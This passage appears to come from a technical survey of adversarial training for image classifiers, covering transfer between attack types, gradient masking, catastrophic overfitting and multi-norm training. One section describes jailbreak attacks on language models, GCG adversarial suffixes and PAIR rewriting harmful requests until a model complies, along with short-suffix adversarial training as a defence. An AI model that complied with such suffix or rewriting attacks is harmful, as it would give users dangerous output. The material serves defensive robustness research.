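Acc is the accuracy of model M under attack A at budget ε_k. ATA, or adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy that adversarial training on A itself achieved at that budget. UAR therefore compares a model with specialists, which are models trained on the attack being tested. For ℓ∞, the six budgets run from 1 to 32 levels out of 255. The best specialist's accuracy falls from 84.6% at the smallest budget to 12.9% at the largest, and averages 60.5% across all six. A model with a UAR of 50 averages half of that, or about 30%.

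The specialist may train at a different budget from the one in the test, because matching the two isn't always best. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the warping budget in training, accuracy against the original warping attack rose from 53.9% to 76.1%. Accuracy against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks stayed at or below 0.5%, so training on a wider range of warps gave no useful protection against pixel changes.

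Kang and colleagues also had to make budgets comparable across attacks measured in different units. For each attack, the smallest candidate budget left an adversarially trained model's accuracy within three points of accuracy on clean images. The largest either reduced an adversarially trained model's accuracy below 25% or produced images that would confuse people. From the budgets in between, each double the last, they picked the six whose ATA values were closest to those for ℓ∞. The match is imperfect, since at the largest budget the best specialist scored 64.7% against fog but only 1.1% against JPEG.

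Testing a wide range of attack strengths matters because one ℓ2-trained network appeared to resist weak elastic attacks, which warp the image, well but failed against strong ones. A test at a single low strength would have suggested that robustness to ℓ2 attacks carries over to elastic attacks.

The attacks in this study alter each image to make the model assign it to one randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing just any mistake, so these accuracies are higher than they would be in tests that count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker.

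### Training harder on ℓ∞ attacks

The main measure is the unseen mean, which is the mean UAR over six attacks reserved for testing: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. Defenders may train on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks. The table gives results for selected training budgets, in colour levels out of 255, and its last column gives relative transfer to the unseen mean.

| Training attack and budget | Clean accuracy | UAR on training attack | Mean UAR on six unseen attacks | Relative transfer |
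|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 (ℓ∞), 17.2 (ℓ2) | 14.0 | n/a |
| ℓ∞, 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 | 0.43 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 | 0.44 |
| ℓ∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 | 0.29 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 | 0.22 |
| ℓ2, 150 | 86.6% | 49.4 | 27.1 | 0.41 |
| ℓ2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 82.0 | 46.8 | 0.51 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 88.5 | 50.7 | 0.51 |
| ℓ2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 87.7 | 50.5 | 0.52 |

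Increasing the ℓ∞ training budget up to 4 helps against all attacks. Raising it from 4 to 32 increases the ℓ∞ score by 16 points but lowers the mean score on unseen attacks by 10.5 points and halves relative transfer. The ℓ2 score falls from 73.6 to 41.9, even though ℓ2 attacks also change pixel values. A developer who tested only on ℓ∞ attacks would choose a budget of 16 and miss the loss of robustness to other attacks.

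Kang and colleagues suggest that training at large budgets overfits to ℓ∞ distortions, at the expense of other attacks. These models may also just make more mistakes in general, since clean accuracy drops by 13 points between budgets of 4 and 32. But that can't fully explain the result, because the ℓ2-trained model with a budget of 4,800 has even lower clean accuracy, at 68.3%, yet its mean on unseen attacks is 50.5. This comparison is consistent with overfitting, but Kang and colleagues did not test that explanation directly.

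Training on ℓ2 attacks has no such turning point within the budgets tried. The unseen mean levels off at about 50, and relative transfer rises slowly from 0.41 to 0.52. ℓ∞ training with a budget of 4 and ℓ2 training with a budget of 1,200 give the same gain on their own attack, 64.8 points, so the two can be compared at equal strength. The unseen mean rises by 28.3 points with ℓ∞ training and 32.8 with ℓ2 training. This is a modest advantage for ℓ2, and it may partly depend on which six attacks were used for testing.

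OpenAI, where some of the research took place, summarised the study by saying that robustness from adversarial training "does not transfer broadly to unforeseen distortions". This fairly describes the remaining gap. For each attack, a model trained specifically against it scored above 80, while the best ℓ2-trained model averaged 50.7 on unseen attacks. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together raised that average only to 50.9. But the undefended model averaged 14.0, so adversarial training still gave substantial protection against attacks it did not include.

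### Which attacks protect against which

ℓ2 training helped substantially against every attack except fog. It helped even against elastic warping, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like small changes to pixel values. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, an earlier paper by the same team, found similar results on a smaller grid. In that paper, ℓ2 training did slightly worse than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks but better against ℓ1, ℓ2, JPEG and elastic attacks.

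How well a model resists ℓ∞ attacks depends greatly on which attack it was trained on. In a study of 48 models by Kang and colleagues, an undefended model scored 7.3 against ℓ∞ attacks. Training on strong elastic attacks raised that score to 31, on ℓ1 attacks to 59, and on ℓ2 attacks to about 80. Increasing the elastic training budget from 2 to 8 raised the score against elastic attacks from 68 to 91 but lowered the ℓ∞ score from 37 to 31.

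The elastic result seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 table, where training on warps left only 0.1% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, but the two experiments used different datasets, warping attacks and perturbation budgets. UAR includes changes as small as 1/255, while Laidlaw and colleagues tested only at 8/255. A model that resists only the smallest pixel changes would therefore score above zero on UAR but fail Laidlaw and colleagues' test.

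Laidlaw and colleagues, a separate team, also ran a grid on ImageNet-100, which serves as a partial check. They chose the budgets by showing people the original and the attacked image for one second each and asking whether the two differed. At the budgets in the table below, people answered "different" for 11% of ℓ∞ pairs, 12% of ℓ2 pairs, 16% of JPEG pairs and 17% of warped pairs, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. The table omits recolouring because people noticed it much more often, in 42% of pairs.

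| Training attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| ℓ2 | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% |
| JPEG | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% |
| Warping | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% |

The advantage of ℓ2 training is much larger here than in the UAR scores. Relative transfer is 1.12 from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ and 0.07 from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. The table also shows that calling two attacks similar or dissimilar is misleading without giving a direction. Training on ℓ2 attacks gave 56.6% accuracy against JPEG attacks, but training on JPEG attacks gave 1.8% against ℓ2, so the second result alone would suggest that the two are unrelated.

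Laidlaw and colleagues offer two observations that may explain the poor transfer. The images on which an ℓ2 attack succeeds overlap only partly with those on which warping succeeds. They also found that the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size of the changes varied enormously between kinds of attack, even when people found the changes about equally hard to see. They infer from these distances that an ℓ∞ budget large enough to cover warping would have to be huge, and that training on it would ruin the model. This inference fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that larger ℓ∞ budgets eventually made things worse. It also led Laidlaw's team to train on a distance closer to human perception instead.

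### How the figures have aged

The accuracies are out of date. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, list an adversarially trained network from 2021 that reaches 66.6% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with the 49.0% above. They also copy most of the earlier paper's CIFAR-10 grid as a baseline for their own defence, so their table doesn't replicate those results.

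The overall pattern is better supported than any single score. Kang and colleagues repeated part of their grid with new random seeds and reran the attacks with 50 steps instead of 200, and found only minor differences. On ImageNet-100, both teams found that ℓ2 training protects against a wider range of attacks than ℓ∞ training. Neither team showed that this holds for newer or larger networks, and the CIFAR-10 results at smaller ℓ2 budgets are a reason not to assume it does.

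Both ImageNet-100 grids use a single architecture, so they can't show whether robustness transfers better to unseen attacks in larger models. The closest comparison is between networks without adversarial training, which Kang and colleagues also tested. The mean score on the six unseen attacks was 12.0 for ResNet-18, 13.2 for ResNet-50 and 13.4 for the much larger ResNeXt-101. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each picture without using adversarial attacks, scored 23.2. For networks of that period without adversarial training, a better training method improved robustness to unseen attacks far more than a larger model did.

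## Stronger attacks and larger budgets than those used in training

Better training can in principle stop an attacker who searches harder within the perturbation budget used in training. But no training can make a model robust to arbitrarily large budgets, because a big enough change turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can happen, for example, when the loss is flat close to an image but rises steeply a little further out. An attack that follows the gradient from the image then gets no useful direction and fails, even though some inputs within its budget would fool the model.

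*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three common causes of obfuscated gradients. Some defences include operations that leave the gradient missing or wrong, some add randomness that changes it from one query to the next, and some use very deep computations that can make it vanish or explode. Of nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model, seven relied on one of these effects.

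Adversarial training can cause gradient masking too. Training on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack, replaces the highest loss near each input with the loss at the point that step reaches. A model can make this loss small by classifying nearby inputs correctly, or by changing its loss surface so that the single step misses the inputs it still gets wrong. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports evidence of the second. FGSM attacks on its adversarially trained models produced images that even undefended models classified easily, so training had weakened the attack itself.

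### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It classified 85.18% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack with the same budget. The network had been fairly robust earlier in training, then lost all of its robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), which they named catastrophic overfitting.

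Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, traced the collapse to a change in the shape of the loss. They measured it with gradient alignment:

$$\operatorname{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\;\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

Here η is random noise within the budget. The cosine is 1 if the gradient points the same way at the image and at the noisy copy, and about 0 if the two directions are unrelated. When the loss is linear across the whole perturbation set, alignment is 1 and a single FGSM step finds the exact maximum.

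Early in training, the loss is close to that ideal. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so training on the cheap attack was nearly as good as training on the expensive one. Around epoch 23, the network's loss surface bent sharply:

| Measure, on test images | Just before the collapse | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
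| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The FGSM examples became easy to classify at that point, so the problem did not show up in the training loss. A developer who tested only with FGSM would think that robustness had doubled.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a small network, with one convolutional layer and four filters, can also collapse. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified fine-grained noise, so tiny changes to the image switched many of the network's units on or off and changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

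### How strong the training attack needs to be

Wong and colleagues prevented the collapse in their setting by starting each FGSM attack from a random point inside the budget instead of from the clean image. This raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 44.01%. Using a step of 10/255 and moving the result back inside the budget raised it to 46.06%, but with a step of 16/255, accuracy fell to 0.00% again. Training on seven-step PGD gave 50.69%, but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM.

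They suggested that random starts help by adding variety to the changes seen in training. Plain FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full budget, so a network might learn to resist only changes of exactly that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples in which every value had moved by the full budget. The resulting network scored 50.64%, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD, so it did not need the variety. The pair argue that random starts work by shortening the average change, which keeps it in the region where the loss is nearly straight. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 scored 45.35%, almost the same as their 45.60% with random starts. Both runs stopped training early if a collapse began.

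Random starts delay the collapse and raise the budget at which it occurs, but they don't prevent it. They raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), random starts delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead added a training penalty, GradAlign, that keeps gradient alignment high. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

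Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that, before the collapse, a few training attacks start to lower the loss instead of raising it, and proposes a penalty against them. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has almost entirely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a model learns to react to a planted trigger. *SORA* (2026) still treats the collapse as a problem that training methods must avoid.

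Robustness can largely survive when the attacker searches harder. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against 40 steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 93.2% against one 40-step run and 89.3% when the attacker ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Wong and colleagues used software that computes exact robustness to test a small MNIST network trained on FGSM from random starts. At a budget of 0.1, smaller than the training budget, its accuracy was 97.53% under PGD and 96.8% under the worst possible attack. A weak training attack can give real robustness, but developers have to test that robustness with a strong one. Wong and colleagues found that running five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch is enough to detect a collapse in robustness.

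### Beyond the training budget

For larger budgets, Mądry and colleagues plotted accuracy against ε, and their MNIST curve has the cliff described earlier, just past the training value of 0.3. The CIFAR-10 results in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) suggest a steadier decline. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with several methods at 8/255 or 16/255, then attacked them with GAMA, a strong 100-step gradient attack. The methods included TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's answers on clean and attacked images, and AWP, which adds a step that perturbs the model's weights during training.

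| Training method and budget | Clean images | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 15.8% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 19.3% |
| AWP, 8/255 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 19.7% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 10.1% |
| AWP, 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.9% | 15.9% |

The PGD-trained network's accuracy drops 32 points between clean images and attacks at its training budget of 8/255, then another 33 when the budget doubles to 16/255. Accuracy therefore falls about as fast beyond the training budget as within it, though three measurements give only a rough curve. Relative transfer from 8/255 to 16/255, again approximated by the ratio of the two scores in the same row, is 0.32 for PGD and 0.39 for both TRADES and AWP.

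Training at 16/255 is a poor remedy. With PGD, it raises accuracy against 16/255 attacks by 11 points but lowers accuracy on clean images by 16. With TRADES and AWP, it lowers accuracy on every test in the table, including attacks at the budget used in training.

### When the change alters the right answer

Part of the reason is that the training objective assumes no allowed change alters the right answer. Mądry and colleagues point out an extreme case where this is false. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget just above 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey square. A classifier must give that square a single answer, so it can be right for at most one class.

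If a cat picture and a dog picture differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value, the picture halfway between them is within ε of both. No classifier, whatever its size or training, can be robust at budget ε on both originals, because it would have to label the halfway picture as both a cat and a dog.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, introduced an invariance attack, which makes a small change that alters an image's true label but not the model's answer. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. The attack worked on leading adversarially trained models and on models with certified robustness. In some cases, the model's answer was proven to stay the same for any change within the budget, but people assigned the altered image to a different class, so the proven answer was wrong. They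 also found that defences against ordinary attacks made models more vulnerable to this one.

For CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues consider changes of 8/255 imperceptible. At 16/255, some attacked pictures look partly like another class, such as a frog that has begun to resemble a deer. At 32/255, a person would label many of them differently. Low-contrast pictures change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. If a model has 20% robust accuracy at 16/255, some of its errors are therefore answers that a person might accept, and 100% accuracy would not be desirable.

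### Training for large budgets

Addepalli and colleagues designed a method called Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training for this middle range, where the oracle is a person who labels the altered picture. Labelling each attack during training would cost too much, so the method tries to generate the two kinds of change separately. For a maximum budget of 16/255:

1. The training budget starts at 4/255 and later grows steadily. Up to 12/255, the network trains to give attacked images the same answer as the originals.
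2. Beyond that, every other training step uses attacks that are likely to change the picture's class. The method makes an attack at a budget of 16/255 or more and then shrinks the change to the current budget. It trains the network to give the shrunken version an answer between its answers on the clean image and on the full attack, so a half-frog, half-deer need not count as purely a frog.
3. The remaining steps use attacks that should preserve the class. The attacker has to raise the loss while keeping the image similar to the original, according to a learned measure of how people see images. The network trains to keep its original answer.

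The second step uses the network's prediction in place of a person's judgment. Addepalli and colleagues justify this by noting that images produced by strong attacks on robust networks tend to look like the class the network predicts.

Their ResNet-18 scored 80.2% on clean images, 51.4% under GAMA at 8/255 and 22.7% at 16/255. AWP trained at 8/255 scored slightly higher on clean images but lower under both attacks. PGD training at 16/255 scored higher at that budget, with 26.7%. Some of that lead could come from images whose class has really changed, so Addepalli and colleagues also used Square, a random-search attack that tends to preserve the class. PGD training at 16/255 was still ahead, at 32.3% against 31.2%. The main benefit of the new method is that it is nearly as robust as PGD training at the large budget and scores 15 points higher on clean images.

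The new method may also avoid a problem seen earlier on ImageNet-100, where raising the ℓ∞ training budget too far reduced robustness to other attacks. With a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, it scored 34.5% against ℓ2 attacks of length 1, compared with 28.9% for AWP.

### Network size and larger budgets

Addepalli and colleagues did not set out to test whether larger networks keep more of their robustness beyond the training budget, but they did train three sizes of network with AWP. These are the CIFAR-10 results under GAMA:

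| Network | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.1% | 19.7% | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34 | 52.6% | 20.2% | 0.38 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.3% | 23.7% | 0.42 |

The largest network is more robust at both budgets, but it keeps only a slightly larger share of its robustness at 16/255. On CIFAR-100, that share rises from 0.34 for ResNet-18 to 0.37 for WideResNet-34-10. These differences are not good evidence that size helps robustness extend to larger budgets, because they are small and each row is a single result. The largest CIFAR-10 network also trained for 200 epochs instead of 110. Addepalli and colleagues tuned the training budgets of the methods they compared against, so the three networks may not have used the same one.

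### Short suffixes against long ones

For language models, a stronger attack usually means more GCG iterations, such as 128 in testing after 64 in training, and a larger budget means a longer suffix. An attacker who can only add tokens leaves the harmful request in place, so it is normally still correct to refuse, however long the suffix is. Text therefore has no obvious counterpart to the grey square. But long suffixes take a lot of compute to optimise during training, so it would help if training on short ones also protected against long ones.

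Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that the length of the training suffix needs to grow only with the square root of the length of the attacker's suffix. If the attacker's suffix is four times as long, the training suffix needs to be only twice as long.

They proved a version of this for a much simpler model, a single layer of attention without the usual non-linear step. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a regression problem. Each example has d input numbers, x, and an answer, y = w·x, where the weights w differ from prompt to prompt. The model has to work out the answer for one further x. The attacker adds M more examples to the end of the prompt and can move the inputs of each by a limited distance, which stands in for choosing M adversarial tokens. Fu and colleagues replaced the training loss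 with an upper bound that they could solve exactly, then bounded the error of the trained model:

$$\text{error}\;\le\; O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The last term gives the square-root rule. An attack four times longer multiplies M²_test by 16, and doubling the training length multiplies M⁴_train by 16, so the two cancel. The powers differ because training on longer suffixes makes the model rely less on the examples in its prompt, and the error depends on the square of that reduction.

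This guarantee is weak. If the d inputs are independent with variance 1, a model that ignores its prompt and always answers zero has an average error of d/2, while the full bound is never below 2d. Adversarial training also pushes the simple model's answers towards zero. With d = 20, N = 100 and an attacker who can move each example by √20, about its typical length, its answers average 83% of the correct value without adversarial training and 8% after training on 20 adversarial examples. The theorem therefore suggests how the two lengths might be related, but it doesn't show that the resulting model is useful.

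The experiments on real models are more informative. Fu and colleagues trained five open models, including Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them on suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success rates by at least 30% at every length tested. For Vicuna-7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes. The models became less helpful, but the quality of their answers stayed close to or above that of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

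Across training and test lengths, GCG's success rate rose with √M_test / M_train, with a correlation above 0.7 for all five models. This supports the general claim that training on short suffixes protects against longer ones, but it does not establish the square root specifically, because other formulas that rise with test length and fall with training length could fit too. The relationship was less reliable for other suffix attacks. For Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ, another token-search attack. All five models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiments cannot show whether model size matters.

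Training on longer suffixes did not always protect better against PAIR, an attack that uses no suffix. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the harmful request until the target complies. Against Vicuna-7B, it succeeded 84% of the time before adversarial training, 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, 42% after 20-token suffixes and 55% after 50-token suffixes.

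## Training image classifiers on several attacks at once

Training on one attack leaves a classifier open to others, so an obvious remedy is to train on several. The set S in the training objective then becomes the union of several perturbation sets, for example an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 budget. Union accuracy is the natural measure of success. The practical difficulty is that running a separate attack for each set multiplies the computation in every training update.

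### How to combine the attacks

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two methods, both of which run every attack separately on each training image. The average method trains on the mean loss across the n attacks, and the worst-case method trains only on the attack with the highest loss:

$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(w,x+\delta,y)\qquad L_{\text{worst}}=\max_{i}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(w,x+\delta,y)$$

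The worst-case loss matches the goal of high union accuracy. The average loss can be low even for a model that fails against one attack, if it does well against the rest. But the worst-case method discards attacks it has already computed.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, objected that each attack in these methods searches its own set and ignores the others. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), merges the attacks into one search. Each step of the search works as follows:

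1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
2. Take three trial steps from that image. The ℓ∞ step changes every pixel value by the same small amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient itself, and the ℓ1 step changes only the 5 to 20 values with the largest gradients.
3. Move each trial image back inside the budget for its own norm.
4. Keep the trial image with the highest loss and start the next step from there.

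The search can therefore begin with ℓ1 steps and finish as an ℓ∞ attack. The model trains on the image it ends with.

A faster method picks one norm at random for each batch of images and runs only that attack. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) refined this into extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), which drops ℓ2 and picks between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks in proportion to the model's recent error rate against each. If the model gets 60% of images wrong under ℓ1 attacks and 30% under ℓ∞ attacks, two thirds of the batches use ℓ1.

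Croce and Hein drop ℓ2 from training because of their earlier result that an affine classifier robust to two sets of perturbations is also robust to everything in the convex hull of those sets. With budgets of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, the hull contains every ℓ2 perturbation of size up to 0.62, which is more than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. They conjecture that the guarantee holds roughly for neural networks.

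They also found that developers don't need to train from scratch. They can instead fine-tune a network that is already robust to attacks in one norm, which takes three epochs on CIFAR-10 or one on ImageNet. The table compares the methods on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with attack budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Cost relative to ℓ∞ training | Union accuracy, three epochs of fine-tuning | Union accuracy, trained from scratch |
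|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 151 | 1.0 | 7.7% (starting network) | 6.3% |
| Random norm | 161 | 1.1 | 41.0% | 40.4% |
| Average | 479 | 3.2 | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| Worst case | 466 | 3.1 | 42.2% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 306 | 2.0 | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 160 | 1.1 | 42.2% | 42.4% |

MSD needs about twice as much compute as training on a single attack, rather than three times, because its three trial steps share one gradient calculation. E-AT needs almost the same amount of compute as training on one attack and comes within two points of the best method. The average method needs the most compute and has the lowest union accuracy of the five methods.

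### The price in robustness

Tramèr and Boneh trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 7.84 for ℓ1.

| Training | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worst case | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

A single network would have a union accuracy of 66.2% if it matched both specialists and failed under ℓ∞ attacks only on images where it also failed under ℓ1 attacks. The worst-case method falls 5.1 points short. For ℓ∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts on MNIST, the best joint network reached 83.8%, compared with 91.4% from the same calculation. Both gaps are within the usual 5–10 points of extra error.

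Training on three norms at once went much worse on MNIST. The attack budgets were 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1. Models trained on a single attack scored 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5%, respectively, against that attack. Models trained on all three reached a union accuracy of only 49.9% with the average method and 52.4% with the worst-case method.

Part of the cause was gradient masking. Most pixels in a picture of a digit are black, with a value of 0. Networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks learn filters that output zero until a pixel rises above 0.3, which is as far as an ℓ∞ attacker can push it. An ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels further, but PGD can't identify which ones to push because these filters have zero gradient at every black pixel. The ℓ∞-trained network scored 78.1% against an ℓ2 version of PGD but only 14.0% against the boundary attack, which uses the model's predictions instead of gradients.

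The network trained on ℓ2 attacks was far more robust to ℓ2 attacks in general than the ℓ∞-trained network, but it scored lower against the same PGD attack, at 74.7%. Joint training with PGD can therefore lower its loss by hiding the weakness instead of fixing it. Tramèr and Boneh found the same kind of filter in their jointly trained networks.

### How much multi steepest descent improves on this

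Maini and colleagues retrained the earlier methods and tested every network with a wide range of attacks, some of which use no gradients. Their CIFAR-10 budgets were 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

| Training | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst case | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
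| Average | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD's union accuracy of 47.0% is only 3.7 points below the accuracy that the model trained only on ℓ∞ attacks achieved against ℓ∞ attacks alone. On MNIST, with the same budgets as Tramèr and Boneh, MSD reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the worst-case method and 34.9% for the averaging method.

The size of MSD's lead depends on how well the other methods are tuned. In Croce and Hein's later comparison, also on a ResNet-18, MSD scored 43.9% and the worst-case method 44.0%. In Maini and colleagues' MNIST experiments, about 40% of the training settings tried for MSD gave more than 50% robust accuracy, while only 10% of those tried for the worst-case method gave more than 40%. MSD's main advantages may therefore be that it is easier to tune and takes about two thirds of the time.

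### Large networks and the cost of covering more attacks

Quick fine-tuning made joint training practical on much larger networks. Croce and Hein took a WideResNet-70-16 trained on ℓ∞ attacks and raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% in three epochs. As far as they knew in 2022, this was the highest reported for CIFAR-10, but that result is too old to be a good guide to what is possible now. On ImageNet, the best result was 26.7%, from a small vision transformer fine-tuned for one epoch, with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1.

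Fine-tuning a model on a new attack must also include the old attacks, or the model loses much of its robustness to them. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the WideResNet-70-16 on ℓ1 attacks alone, its accuracy under them rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, but its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. Fine-tuning with E-AT, which uses both attacks, gave 58.3% under ℓ1 and 54.3% under ℓ∞.

The fine-tuned networks also offer some evidence on whether size reduces the cost of covering several attacks. The table lists five of them from smallest to largest. The cost is the difference between accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks before fine-tuning and union accuracy afterwards. (ℓ∞ is the hardest of the three attacks at these budgets, so the ℓ∞ specialist sets a rough ceiling on union accuracy.)

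| Network | Extra training images | ℓ∞ accuracy before | Union accuracy after E-AT | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | no | 48.1% | 42.2% | 5.9 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 50.9% | 43.4% | 7.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | yes | 62.9% | 50.1% | 12.8 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | no | 56.6% | 46.2% | 10.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | yes | 65.6% | 51.2% | 14.4 |

The largest network has the highest union accuracy, but it also loses the most accuracy in exchange. From ResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks rises by 17.5 points and union accuracy by 9.0. The loss tracks the starting network's ℓ∞ robustness more closely than its size, since WideResNet-28-10 loses more than the larger WideResNet-34-20, which was trained without extra images.

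The fairest comparison of sizes is between WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16, because the same team trained both starting networks with extra data. The larger one has roughly seven times as many parameters. It starts 2.7 points ahead under ℓ∞ attacks and finishes 1.1 points ahead on the union, a difference of 11 images in a test set of 1,000. Croce and Hein found that extra epochs raise union accuracy, so longer fine-tuning might help the larger network more. So far, there is no sign that larger networks lose less accuracy when trained to cover several attacks.

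Limited capacity may not be the main problem. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but at most about 66% on new images under the union of attacks. They suggest that the networks memorised training images because they could not find features that resist both attacks. If so, a larger network would help only if it found better features, since these networks already fit the training data.

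### Attacks left out of training

Union accuracy measures how well training covers a list of attacks. It doesn't measure generalisation beyond the list, which has to be tested with attacks left out of training.

The easiest unseen attacks to defend against are those whose norm lies between two trained norms. In Croce and Hein's tests, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with E-AT on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks scored 66.4% against unseen ℓ2 attacks, compared with 68.7% for a model trained only on ℓ2. When Maini and colleagues removed ℓ2 from MSD training on MNIST, robustness to an ℓ2 PGD attack fell by only 2%. But in Croce and Hein's tests, training on ℓ1 alone already gave 64.9% against ℓ2, so adding ℓ∞ contributed little.

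Attacks that mix the perturbation types used in training are also new to the network. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests of the worst-case method, mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 attacks lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only slightly, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ attacks with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

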